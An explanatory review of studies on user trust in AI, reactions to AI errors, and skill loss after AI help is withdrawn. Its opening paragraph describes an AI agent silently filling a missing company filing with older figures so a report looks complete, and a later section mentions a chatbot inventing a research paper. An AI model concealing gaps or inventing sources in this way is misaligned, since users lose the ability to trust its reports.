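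When an agent does not mention that it could not find or open something, the user may not notice the resulting error. For example, if an analyst asks for a comparison of five competitors and one company's filing is missing, the agent can cover the other four and explain the gap, which leaves the report incomplete. If it fills the gap with older figures without saying so, the report looks complete. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced such omissions. An analyst could try asking any agent to list whatever it could not find or open, although OpenAI's result is about its own instructions and may not carry over.

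### When people choose the questions

A test usually gives every model the same questions. Actual users choose what to ask, and their choices depend on what they think the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, define a model's performance in the hands of its users as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)), summed over all questions x.

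Here f is the model, f(x) is its answer to question x, and t is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term h(x | f) is the share of users' questions to this model that are question x. An ordinary test replaces h with a fixed list of questions, the same for every model, so a model that gets more questions right always scores higher. When people choose the questions, a better model can score lower, because it can lead people to ask questions that it cannot answer.

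Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The second answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but can't do single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Users of the first model soon notice its limits and give it only arithmetic, so it scores 100%. Users of the second see it solve advanced problems and assume it can do all mathematics. If they give it the same number of questions of each of the three kinds, it scores 67%.

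The second model correctly answers every question the first one does and more, but it can still be worse for the user if its wrong answers waste enough time. With ten questions of each kind, the first model gives ten right answers and leaves the user to work out the other 20. The second gives 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. If a right answer saves five minutes and a wrong one wastes an hour, the first model saves the user 50 minutes, while the second loses them more than eight hours. If a wrong answer wastes only one minute, the second model saves 90 minutes and is the better choice. With this mix of questions, the two models save the same amount of time when a wrong answer wastes as much time as a right one saves.

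The researchers proved that this kind of reversal is always possible when one model correctly answers everything another does and neither is always right or always wrong. Some way of choosing questions will then make the weaker model score higher. The proof does not show that people choose questions that way, so the researchers needed a survey to test this.

### How people generalise from one answer

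To measure the human generalization function, Vafa and colleagues showed online participants a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then showed the participants a model's response to a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgments, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. For example, seeing a model answer a question about a television comedy does not make people more or less confident in its arithmetic. The researchers therefore used early answers to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and collected more judgments on those. This made the survey more informative, but it also made the full set of judgments unrepresentative of everyday use.

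People's generalisations followed patterns that a computer could learn. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey, and it predicted which pairs would change people's estimates much better than a simple rule based on whether the first answer was right. BERT scored 0.81 and the rule scored 0.60 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. BERT's predictions suggest that wrong answers change people's estimates more often than right ones. For randomly chosen pairs, the average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

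The difficulty of the questions also seemed to affect people's expectations. In one example, a correct answer to a simple question about colours was unlikely to change what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to. This is a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who can't name a colour will probably struggle with chemistry. But an AI system's capability can be uneven, as the "yummy" anagram shows, so judging it this way can lead users to give up on a system that would have done the harder task well.

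People can also overestimate a model. Participants who saw the largest version of Llama-2 calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could solve a plain arithmetic problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong. In another pair of questions, the model kept track of three football players who swapped positions but failed on an almost identical question. These mistakes by participants are understandable, since almost anyone would expect a model that solves the first problem to solve the second.

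Vafa and colleagues then tested eight models to see how well people's likely expectations matched each model's answers. A model scored well if people correctly expected which questions it would get right or wrong. To represent more cautious users, the researchers gave wrong answers more weight. For a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on a model, a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. The table shows scores for three of the eight models, where 1 is a perfect match.

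| Model | User wants to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (small) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (largest) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% level and worst at the 99% level. The researchers conclude that people can become too confident in larger models after a short interaction, and that this makes those models a worse choice where mistakes have serious consequences.

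The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. At the 99% level, the gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is about one percentage point, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The expectations came from BERT's predictions, not directly from people. The score also does not reflect how cautious users would choose. At the 99% level it depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and the figures imply that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance of answering those correctly. Someone who insisted on 99% would not have used the model for them.

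The models are also old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people to generalise differently as they got to know the technology. The part of their work that holds up best is the argument that a model's value to its users depends partly on whether they can tell where it will succeed, and that a higher score on a fixed test does not guarantee that they can.

### Teaching people where a model fails

If people generalise badly on their own, training might help. In a 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues identified the kinds of question that a model often got wrong, described each kind in plain language, and trained users to avoid the model for those. The training improved people's accuracy when an image-recognition system was helping them, but not when a language model was helping them answer exam-style questions.

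Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why. One possibility was that language models' errors have no pattern worth teaching. The researchers looked for groups of questions that the model got wrong at least a third of the time, and calculated what share of all the model's errors each group contained. Both measures matter because a warning about "complex problem solving" would cover many errors but also many tasks that the model does well, while a very narrow warning would be accurate but seldom useful.

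In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo was error-prone on five groups of problems, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one such group, with 11.2% of its errors. A user who learned to recognize that group perfectly would still have no warning of almost 90% of GPT-4o's errors. As a model improves, users may have fewer patterns to learn, and the remaining errors may be harder to anticipate.

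Finding the patterns also requires an automatic method in practice, because models change too often for people to do it by hand. The researchers tested four methods and had another AI model rate how well their descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5 depending on the model and the questions. The method from the 2023 study never averaged more than 3.25. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important, so the earlier participants may have learned from poor descriptions.

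Stringham and colleagues then ran a teaching experiment. Twenty people said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam-style questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, taken from the 2023 study, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them became better at predicting when the model would be wrong, and the average improvement was large.

The improvement was also uneven across subjects. Participants' accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Where accuracy fell, participants seem to have applied descriptions that fit the questions poorly. A warning can therefore cause new mistakes if users can't tell which tasks it covers.

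Some of the overall gain may have come just from seeing the questions twice. Everyone received the teaching, so there was no comparison group to measure this effect. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but even after rewriting the instructions they trusted only two of six to have understood the task. Ordinary users may find such training harder to follow than this group did.

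The experiment also did not measure whether people and the AI got more answers right together. The 2023 study found that they did not, and both results could be true. Suppose the AI gets 70 of 100 four-option questions right. After training, a user correctly rejects the AI's help on 20 of the 30 questions it would get wrong, and needlessly rejects it on eight that it would get right. The user has become good at spotting failures but must now answer 28 questions alone.

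A user who can only guess will get about seven of those right, for a total of 69, one fewer than before the training. A user who knows the subject well enough to get 25 right will reach 87. Recognising that the AI will fail helps only if the user has a better alternative, and on an exam question the only alternative is their own knowledge. At work, people may be able to ask a colleague or leave a figure out of a report. In those cases, spotting the failure is very useful even to someone who could not have done the task.

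Any list of weaknesses also goes out of date when the model changes. A user who learned GPT-3.5 Turbo's five weak areas in school mathematics and then switched to GPT-4o would have kept avoiding at least four kinds of problem that no longer met the researchers' threshold for a warning.

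## Experiments on trust and use after an AI error

Users who cannot predict a system's failures will eventually encounter one, and must then decide how much to keep relying on the system. To study that decision, researchers randomly assign people to see a system make different numbers or kinds of errors, then ask how much they trust it or let them bet money on it. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance comes from the errors they saw.

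### Abandoning a better forecaster

Much of this research builds on *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments in which people chose between a person's forecasts and a statistical model's. In the first, 361 participants played the role of a business school admissions officer and predicted real students' percentile rank among their classmates. Some made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, some saw the model's results for 15 students, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

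The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, a task in which their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when they chose between the model and another participant. In three of the four experiments that made the comparison, even people who had seen the model do better than the human were significantly less likely to choose it than those who had never seen its results. The researchers called this reluctance algorithm aversion.

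Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the researchers had described the model as sophisticated and participants then saw it miss by an average of 23 percentile points. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among those who had not seen its results and 2.6 among those who had. Participants' own forecasts missed by more, about 27 points, yet seeing those errors barely changed their confidence in themselves.

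Participants also had to choose a single method for all ten forecasts. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users can usually edit the draft, so algorithm aversion may be weaker with chatbots than the 2015 experiments suggest.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reported a similar loss of trust in an older set of experiments. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who learned why the aid might make errors trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

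### Five confidently wrong answers

A chatbot can state how confident it is, which can inform or mislead users. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a betting game. Participants saw a question, a simulated AI system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgment. They then learned the truth and won or lost the bet. The questions had made-up premises, so participants could not know the answers or look them up.

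Normally, the system was right 70% of the time. It reported 45% to 85% confidence in its right answers and 20% to 55% in its wrong ones, so participants could learn to tell most right answers from wrong ones. After ten normal questions, one group saw five wrong answers in a row, each with 70% to 100% confidence. The system then returned to normal for the remaining 45 questions. A control group saw 60 normal questions.

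The control group bet 7 cents on average, and the group that saw the five confident errors bet 5 cents. Another group saw five right answers with misleadingly low confidence, between 10% and 40%. Its bets fell less, but it then earned 4.2 cents a question, almost as little as the 4.0 cents earned by the group that saw the errors. The control group earned 5.2 cents.

The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The table shows people's bets and judgments on the last 20 questions, and their earnings per question after the errors ended.

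| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet | Correct judgments | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

The researchers collected about 18,000 answers, or roughly 300 people's worth. The figures are somewhat erratic, probably because the groups were small. One confidently wrong answer lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be chance. Five lowered them by 1.4 cents. More errors did not lower bets further, but they kept reducing people's earnings.

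By the end of the game, participants in the row for five errors had relearned to tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group, but they still lacked the confidence to bet as much. Someone who is right 90% of the time gains 0.8 cents on average for every extra cent staked, so their caution cost them money.

The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the system. Participants were betting on their own judgment, and someone who expected an answer to be wrong could bet on that. A low bet therefore shows that people were unsure whether the system was right, not that they expected it to fail.

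The loss of trust also spread to other kinds of question. In another experiment, people answered both trivia and mathematics questions, and the system made its confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents in that subject and by about 0.5 cents in the other. Betting less in both may be sensible if the same fault could affect both. But a user who stops trusting a chatbot's arithmetic may also stop using it for translation, which it might do well.

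A run of errors that starts and stops without notice resembles a temporary behaviour change, such as the Claude Code bug that Anthropic fixed after 15 days. If people react to such faults as they did in the game, some will keep underusing a tool after the provider fixes it. But Dhuliawala and colleagues could observe this only briefly, because the average session lasted 6.7 minutes.

### A bad mistake at the end

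Even one error can reduce trust, depending on when it comes and how serious it is. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people an AI system's labels for 14 images. Participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful pictures. For most groups, the system made one mistake, flagging a harmless image as dangerous. The mistake came on the first image, the last image or a random one, and was either severe or minor, as rated by a separate panel of 117 people. Some groups saw no mistake. Everyone then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

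Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came on the last image, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came there. Some people who saw an early error in the social media task commented that their first impression was poor but became good as the correct labels accumulated.

The drop after a severe final error was clearest in the military task, where trust was 0.85 points lower than in a group that saw no error. In the social media task the difference was 0.55 points, which was not statistically significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgive late, severe errors more readily when the stakes are low. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The study had 16 groups of about 23 people each, and the setting had no significant effect overall. The reported comparisons also imply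 that two social media groups that saw no errors differed by 0.27 points, which is as large as the average difference between severe and minor errors.

Timing may matter because people give recent events too much weight, as the researchers suggest. But trust may also have recovered after an error on the first image, since 13 correct labels followed it and none followed an error on the last. People rated their trust straight after the task, so the study cannot show whether a late error would still lower trust a few days later. Freel and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier research on robots, with late failures doing more damage in one study and severe early failures doing more in another.

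All the errors were false alarms, so the results may not apply to a system that misses real threats. A thesis, *Type of automation failure* (2004), found that false alarms reduced operators' trust significantly more than misses did.

### Frequency or surprise

Users may also leave an AI system because its abilities are uneven. They may trust a system less if it fails at easy tasks than if it fails equally often at hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

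Participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The simplest diagrams had three boxes in a line, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. The tool got one, three or five of the ten wrong. For half the groups, the tool made its errors on the simplest diagrams, and for the other half on the most complex. Participants saw the diagrams from easiest to hardest or the reverse, which made the pattern of errors easier to notice.

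Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each of which earned 50 cents if successful. For each diagram, they named the most they would pay, and the software drew a random price. If the price was no higher than the bid, the participant paid that price and wrote instructions for the tool. Bidding less reduced the chance of buying but not the price, so someone who cares only about average winnings and thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success should bid 30 cents.

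People who had seen more errors bid less. The table compares the average bids with what the chance would have been worth if the tool had kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen.

| Errors seen in ten diagrams | Value at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

The value of using the tool fell by 20 cents between the best record and the worst, but bids fell by only six cents. People who had seen the good record seem to have bid too cautiously, while those who had seen the poor one bid close to what the tool was worth. Participants had to write their own instructions, and any doubts about their ability to do so may explain part of the gap. Even so, people responded to the error rate much less than the money at stake would justify.

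Bids differed little depending on whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had predicted a clear penalty for failing at easy tasks. Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) and Raux and Dreyfuss (2025) had found that people think a system is less accurate if it fails at something easy.

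The results may be compatible, because those studies measured beliefs while the bids measured behavior. Anthis and colleagues also asked participants before and after the task how useful they expected AI to be, and errors on easy diagrams lowered those expectations more. Among people who had seen five errors, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid significantly less if the errors were on easy diagrams. When all five errors were on easy diagrams, this group bid 9 cents less than people who followed AI more closely. The researchers found this by looking through many subgroups, so it needs to be replicated.

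Easy errors may still carry an extra penalty that the experiment did not detect. The estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with an extra penalty of about three cents, which is as much as bids fell between one error and three. The average bids also can't show whether people bid more on the diagrams the tool was likely to get right. Someone who had noticed that the tool failed at simple diagrams should have bid less on those and more on complex ones, which could leave the average unchanged.

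Anthis and colleagues explain the result by separating two properties of a system's pattern of errors. Alignment is how well the pattern matches what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the system can and cannot do. A strange pattern can still be clear. If a tool always fails at three-box diagrams and always succeeds at seven-box ones, its user soon knows when to use it. A pattern can also match expectations without being clear, as when a tool fails more often at hard tasks but the user cannot tell which ones.

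In the experiment, errors on easy diagrams were surprising but about as easy to spot as errors on hard ones. This suggests that people reduce their use of a tool because it fails often, and that surprise adds little as long as they can see where it fails. The researchers expect an unclear pattern of errors to discourage people more than an unexpected one. They propose testing this with errors that occur at random or depend on something hard to notice, such as an unusual character in a label.

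That proposed test would be closer to how users encounter AI failures at work. The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested often failed at a task they had completed on another attempt, a pattern that users could not detect by paying attention to task difficulty. So far, the evidence covers the easier case, showing that people tolerate an uneven tool when they can see its weak spots.

### What a chatbot can say afterwards

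When a user points out a mistake, a chatbot usually apologises. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people which kind of apology they preferred. Participants read three short conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user, Alice, noticed it. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking. In another, it invented a research paper. In the third, it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who wanted to be an engineer.

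Participants then chose between pairs of apologies, each followed by the same correction. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry." An explanatory one added a cause, such as a missed difference in time zones. An empathic one mentioned the effect on Alice, such as confusion over the booking.

People preferred explanatory apologies overall, and the preference was clear for the wrong booking time. For the biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, partly because some thought that blaming the training data sounded like an excuse. For the invented paper, no type of apology was significantly more popular than another. Rote apologies were the least popular overall, though people who chose them often liked how short they were.

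The explanations differed in how much they could help Alice. The one about time zones identifies a specific problem, so she could check the time zone on her next booking. After inventing a paper, the chatbot explained that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them, and then recommended another paper. Alice would be wrong to find that explanation reassuring, because it applies equally to the new paper and gives her a reason to look that one up too.

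The study measured which apology people liked, not whether they later trusted or used the chatbot more. Every apology also came with a successful correction, and Alice accepted it each time, but outside the experiment the second answer may also be wrong. A chatbot that apologises only when a user complains will never apologise for errors the user doesn't notice.

### Repairing trust or making it accurate

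Dzindolet and colleagues found that an explanation can repair trust after an error, but repaired trust is useful only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose a person working alone can judge 75 of 100 slides correctly, while one aid gets 90 right and another gets 60 right. If an explanation restores trust equally well in both cases and the person follows the aid, they will judge 15 more slides correctly with the first aid than they would alone, and 15 fewer with the second.

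To trust an aid accurately, people need information that helps them tell a good aid from a poor one, or an aid's good answers from its bad ones. "The aid mistakes shadows under trees for soldiers" is more useful than "The aid sometimes makes mistakes because it uses an imperfect method", which doesn't help with either. Someone who knows about the shadows can overrule the aid on slides with trees and follow it on the rest. The review *Trust in automation* also considers what makes trust appropriate, since more trust is not always better.

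A larger experiment casts doubt even on whether explanations reliably raise trust. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants made a first estimate, saw an AI system's prediction and could then revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors behind the prediction, and some learned the actual outcome after each case. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

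The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's prediction)

If someone starts at 30% and the AI predicts 70%, a final estimate of 50% scores 0.5 and one of 70% scores 1. Moving past the AI's prediction to 80% scores 1.25, and moving away from it to 20% scores −0.25.

The charts had no reliable effect on this score and did not make people's predictions noticeably more accurate. Learning the outcomes raised the average score, even though it exposed the AI's errors. This conflicts with a simple reading of algorithm aversion, in which people avoid a system after seeing it make errors. One likely reason is that people in this experiment could move part of the way towards the AI's prediction, while participants in the 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues had to choose one forecaster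 or the other.

Higher average trust had little effect on accuracy, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the study's two samples. People who learned the outcomes also made more extreme adjustments. They moved their estimates past the AI's prediction in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without feedback, and away from it in 7%, compared with 3%. Moving away was common after someone had followed the AI and then learned that their own first estimate had been better. Ahn and colleagues found that such reactions made later predictions worse. People treated one bad result as evidence about the next case, although the AI's overall record had hardly changed.

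These charts accompanied every prediction, so the study does not directly test an explanation given after an error. But it shows that trust and accuracy can change independently, which supports Raees and Papangelis's point that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the right advice.

### Ten minutes and ten cents

Most of these experiments lasted less than half an hour. Freel and colleagues note that theirs covered a single session and call for longer studies. Dhuliawala and colleagues add that people often use such systems in bursts, and that the gaps between bursts may weaken feelings of trust or distrust. A loss of trust that lasts for 45 questions in one sitting might be gone by the next morning. It might also become habitual if the user stops opening the tool and so never sees it work well again.

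Participants were also told about errors that workers would have to discover for themselves. Those in the betting game learned the truth after every answer, and those in the diagram experiment saw a summary of the tool's success rate. Chatbot users often get no such feedback, so the experiments may overstate how quickly trust falls at work.

Participants also had little to lose by giving up the system, since someone who bid nothing for the diagram tool missed only the chance of a few cents. People with a deadline may keep using a tool they distrust, so a drop in trust in a short experiment is a poor predictor of a drop in use at work.

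To measure that, researchers would have to introduce known errors into a tool that people already depend on, then track for months how those people check and use it. An employer would have good reason to refuse if the errors could reach a customer.

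## Experiments that take AI help away

The harm from an outage depends partly on how well users can work without the tool. To study this, researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without an AI system, then test everyone without it.

A lower test score in the AI group does not show that anyone got worse. Suppose both groups can solve 60% of a set of problems at the start. The group without AI practises and reaches 75%, while the AI group stays at 60%. The AI group is now 15 points behind, but nobody has lost any skill. For this reason, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of these experiments, separates what people produce with a tool from the change in what they can do alone.

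### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 US adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group could consult GPT-5 on the first 12. The researchers had given the model the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

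The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and the control group solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who couldn't do fractions could pass that check in the AI group by copying the AI's answers, but would fail it in the control group. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. If none of the excluded people could have solved any of the last three problems, including them would bring both groups to about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but the true gap could easily be much smaller than 17 points.

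The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this. Everyone first did three easy fraction problems alone, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. They removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a side panel of worked examples, which disappeared when the AI did, so that both groups lost a source of help.

The third experiment tested reading comprehension with 201 people. For each question, participants read two short texts and worked out how the writer of one would respond to the other. The AI group had help with five questions and then answered three alone. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

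| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

With fairer exclusions, the gap on fractions fell to six percentage points. Each person had three test problems, so this is about one fewer solved problem for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The gap in solved problems remained among people who had got all three easy problems right (78% compared with 85%). In the reading experiment, both differences were significant, though the sample was the smallest of the three.

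### Why the answer-seekers' decline is not a causal finding

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. 61% said they had mainly got answers from it, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification and 89% for those who did not use it.

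Asking for answers may not have caused the harm, because only access to the AI was assigned at random, and participants chose for themselves how to use it. Someone who finds fractions tedious may ask for answers and also do badly on a later test, regardless of any effect the AI has. The groups had scored about the same on the three easy problems, but such a short test can miss real differences in ability, and it barely measures patience.

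The results strongly suggest that the groups already differed before the experiment. The non-users scored 12 points higher than the control group, although neither group had used AI. Choosing not to use a chatbot would not have improved their fractions skills, so the non-users were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. By the same reasoning, the answer-seekers may have been less able or less motivated. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

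### School mathematics with two kinds of help

To find out whether the kind of help matters, researchers have to assign it at random too. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and they then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Some classes practised with their textbooks and notes, others used GPT-4 through an interface like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third set used a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints and never the full solution.

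| Help during practice | Practice score (of 100) | Exam score alone (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Ordinary chat | 42 | 27 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 65 | 32 |

Ordinary chat raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores and made almost no difference to exam scores. Students with ordinary chat did not think they had learned less than the textbook group, and those with the tutor mistakenly thought they had done better on the exam.

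When Bastani and colleagues tested the ordinary chat on the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, so it might have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods. If it had, students should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the model tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. The researchers found no clear sign of this. The model's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high school students should have been able to catch the arithmetic errors. The researchers concluded that most students were copying answers without working through them, and the chat logs fit that conclusion.

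### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning on the job may behave differently from teenagers in a classroom. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

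According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The difference given in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 people in the AI group finished the second task in time, while four of the 26 without AI did not.

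The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical person with AI ran into only one. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing errors taught people how the library works. If so, the AI users got less practice in the skill they would need to catch a silent error in AI-written code.

Within the AI group, people who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, and those who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%. The first group had seven people and the second had four. Like Liu's answer-seekers, they chose how to use the assistant, which weakens the comparison.

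Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping the control group away from AI. In an early pilot, 35% of that group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. They moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited online and asked people not to use outside help, so some of their participants may have cheated. If more of those who cheated on the test were in the control group, the true gap is smaller than the reported one. If more were in the AI group, it is larger.

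### Making help cheaper

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of help. In each puzzle, participants used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, spent 20 minutes on more puzzles with or without AI, and then did a final round alone. In the middle round, they earned 15 cents for each puzzle they solved. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and cost 1.5 cents in one group and 2.7 cents in another. A third group had no AI. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right. The researchers analysed data from 124 people.

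All three groups improved. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. Accuracy in the final round was about the same in every group, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, while the group without AI took 92.

The results fit the idea that easy help slows learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference in improvement between the cheap-help group and the group without AI met only a looser threshold for statistical significance than researchers normally use. So did the difference in the number of help requests, which averaged 6.7 when help was cheap and 3.3 when it was expensive. The difference in final speed was clearer.

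Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. The number of requests did not predict improvement. Participants again chose their own behaviour, so the researchers treat this as an association. Still, it suggests that how often workers use AI, which employers can easily count, may be a poor measure of what they are learning.

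### Four explanations of a drop

When people who lose access to AI do worse than people who never had it, they may have lost skill or missed practice. They may also be putting in less effort, or still be adjusting to working without the tool. An employer would respond differently to each. Retraining, for example, would help with lost skill but would waste money if people only needed an hour to adjust.

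**Lost skill** would show up as a lower score after people use AI than before, on equally hard problems, with no such drop among people who did not use AI. None of these four studies found this. The programmers had no knowledge of Trio to lose, and the puzzle solvers got better. In Liu's second experiment, the answer-seekers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on the three easy problems at the start. But two of the three final problems took more steps than any of the easy ones, so the lower score does not show that people had become worse at fractions.

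**Missed practice** means that the control group learned something from doing the work and the AI group did not. It shows up as a smaller gain, as in the puzzle experiment. Researchers could isolate it by adding a group that spends the practice period on something unrelated. If the AI users did as well as that group, they would have missed practice but lost nothing. Missed practice probably explains much of Liu's result on fractions, because one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared in the practice set. The control group had tried to solve it themselves, while many in the AI group had probably just asked for the answer.

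**Lower effort** means that people could solve the problem but do not try as hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels like more of a burden. Skip rates partly measure this. In each experiment, the extra skipping in the AI group was about half the gap in solved problems (9 points out of 17, 3 out of 6, and 7 out of 13). Even if the AI group had solved all of those extra skipped problems, it would still have been behind. But people can also try less hard without skipping, by guessing or not checking their work.

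Paying for correct answers would help separate effort from ability, because a gap that closes when money is at stake was probably due to effort. Liu's participants earned the same even if they skipped problems. Bastani's students had a reason to try because the exam counted towards their grades, but those who had used ordinary chat still did worse, so lower effort is a less convincing explanation for Bastani's result than for Liu's result on fractions.

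**Disruption** is the effect of losing a tool in the middle of a job. Someone used to asking and copying must suddenly find another way to work, and may be annoyed. Liu and colleagues tried to account for this by taking a side panel away from the control group, but the panel held worked examples that people had already seen, so losing it was much less disruptive than losing an assistant that does the work. A better method is to warn people, wait a day and test them again. A drop in performance caused by disruption should then disappear, while one caused by missed practice should remain. In a real outage, disruption is part of the harm, so there is less reason to remove it from studies of workers during outages.

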